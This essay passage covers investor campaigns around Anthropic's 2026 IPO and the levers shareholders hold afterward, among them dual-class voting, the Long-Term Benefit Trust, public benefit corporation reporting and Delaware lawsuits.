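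Before a company lists, investors can threaten not to buy its shares. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, tried this with Anthropic in autumn 2026. It called on the company to delay its listing over safety concerns, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It also asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. The banks had little reason to agree, because they earn their fees when a listing goes ahead.

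In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, also asked Anthropic to delay its IPO. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that his letter to Dario Amodei cited growing concerns about safety and security. Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow down, so they disagreed mostly about whether Anthropic should go public in the meantime.

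Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that by early November some potential investors doubted Anthropic could list that month. On 10 November, SOC Investment Group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Anthropic listed nine days later. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that its shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price. Demand from other investors more than made up for any buyers the letter deterred.

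In *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026), some analysts called Anthropic's more than 90 pages of risk disclosure unprecedented and suggested that investors might demand a higher return from AI companies for a while. That would raise the cost of capital for both careful and careless developers, unless investors could tell them apart.

The campaign asked Anthropic, which had eager buyers for its shares, to make a large concession on a short deadline. An offer to buy shares if Anthropic first agreed to publish its security audit figures would have been easier to accept, and it would have given investors a commitment they could check after the listing.

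### What shareholders can do at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and they also own about 21% of the public Class A shares. Everyone else therefore has at most 39% of the vote. If a safety resolution won 38% of outside votes, as the training-data resolution at Alphabet did, the official result would be about 15%. Investors should ask Anthropic to publish results by class of share, as a 2026 resolution at Meta proposed there, so that the official total doesn't obscure strong outside support.

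People who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day can't file a resolution until November 2027, so their resolution probably wouldn't reach a vote before 2028. They can vote sooner on the three directors the trust doesn't choose, but outside votes can decide those elections only if the founders can't reach a majority. An investor with a good argument should therefore talk to all seven founders, because persuading a few might be enough to break their majority.

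The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks the other four directors, and shareholders have no vote on them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust doesn't manage the company day to day and influences it mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Investors could still ask the trustees what safety information they receive and what would lead them to replace a director. Lichtenberg reports that one of the trust's five seats was empty in late October. The four trustees at the time were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, so investors could suggest an AI security specialist for the fifth seat.

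Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps investors make a case based on public safety. Gadinis describes a July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus only on shareholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations must also weigh other people's interests. Anthropic's investors can therefore argue for a safety measure that doesn't pay, whereas investors in an ordinary Delaware company have to show that it does.

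ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Shareholders could ask Anthropic to commit now to reporting the same safety metrics each time, such as audit findings and incident reports filed late, so that it can't later choose whichever figures look best.

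Shareholders can also sue. Those who hold $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can ask a Delaware court to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. They would rarely win, because the court accepts decisions by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person could approve them. But a lawsuit led to a new risk committee at Alphabet, and the founders can't use their majority of votes to block a lawsuit.

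Investors may have more influence if Anthropic later needs to sell more shares or borrow in a weaker market. Pension funds and lenders could then require independent security audits as a condition of funding. They would need to agree on this condition beforehand, because Anthropic could otherwise raise the money from whichever investors asked for least.
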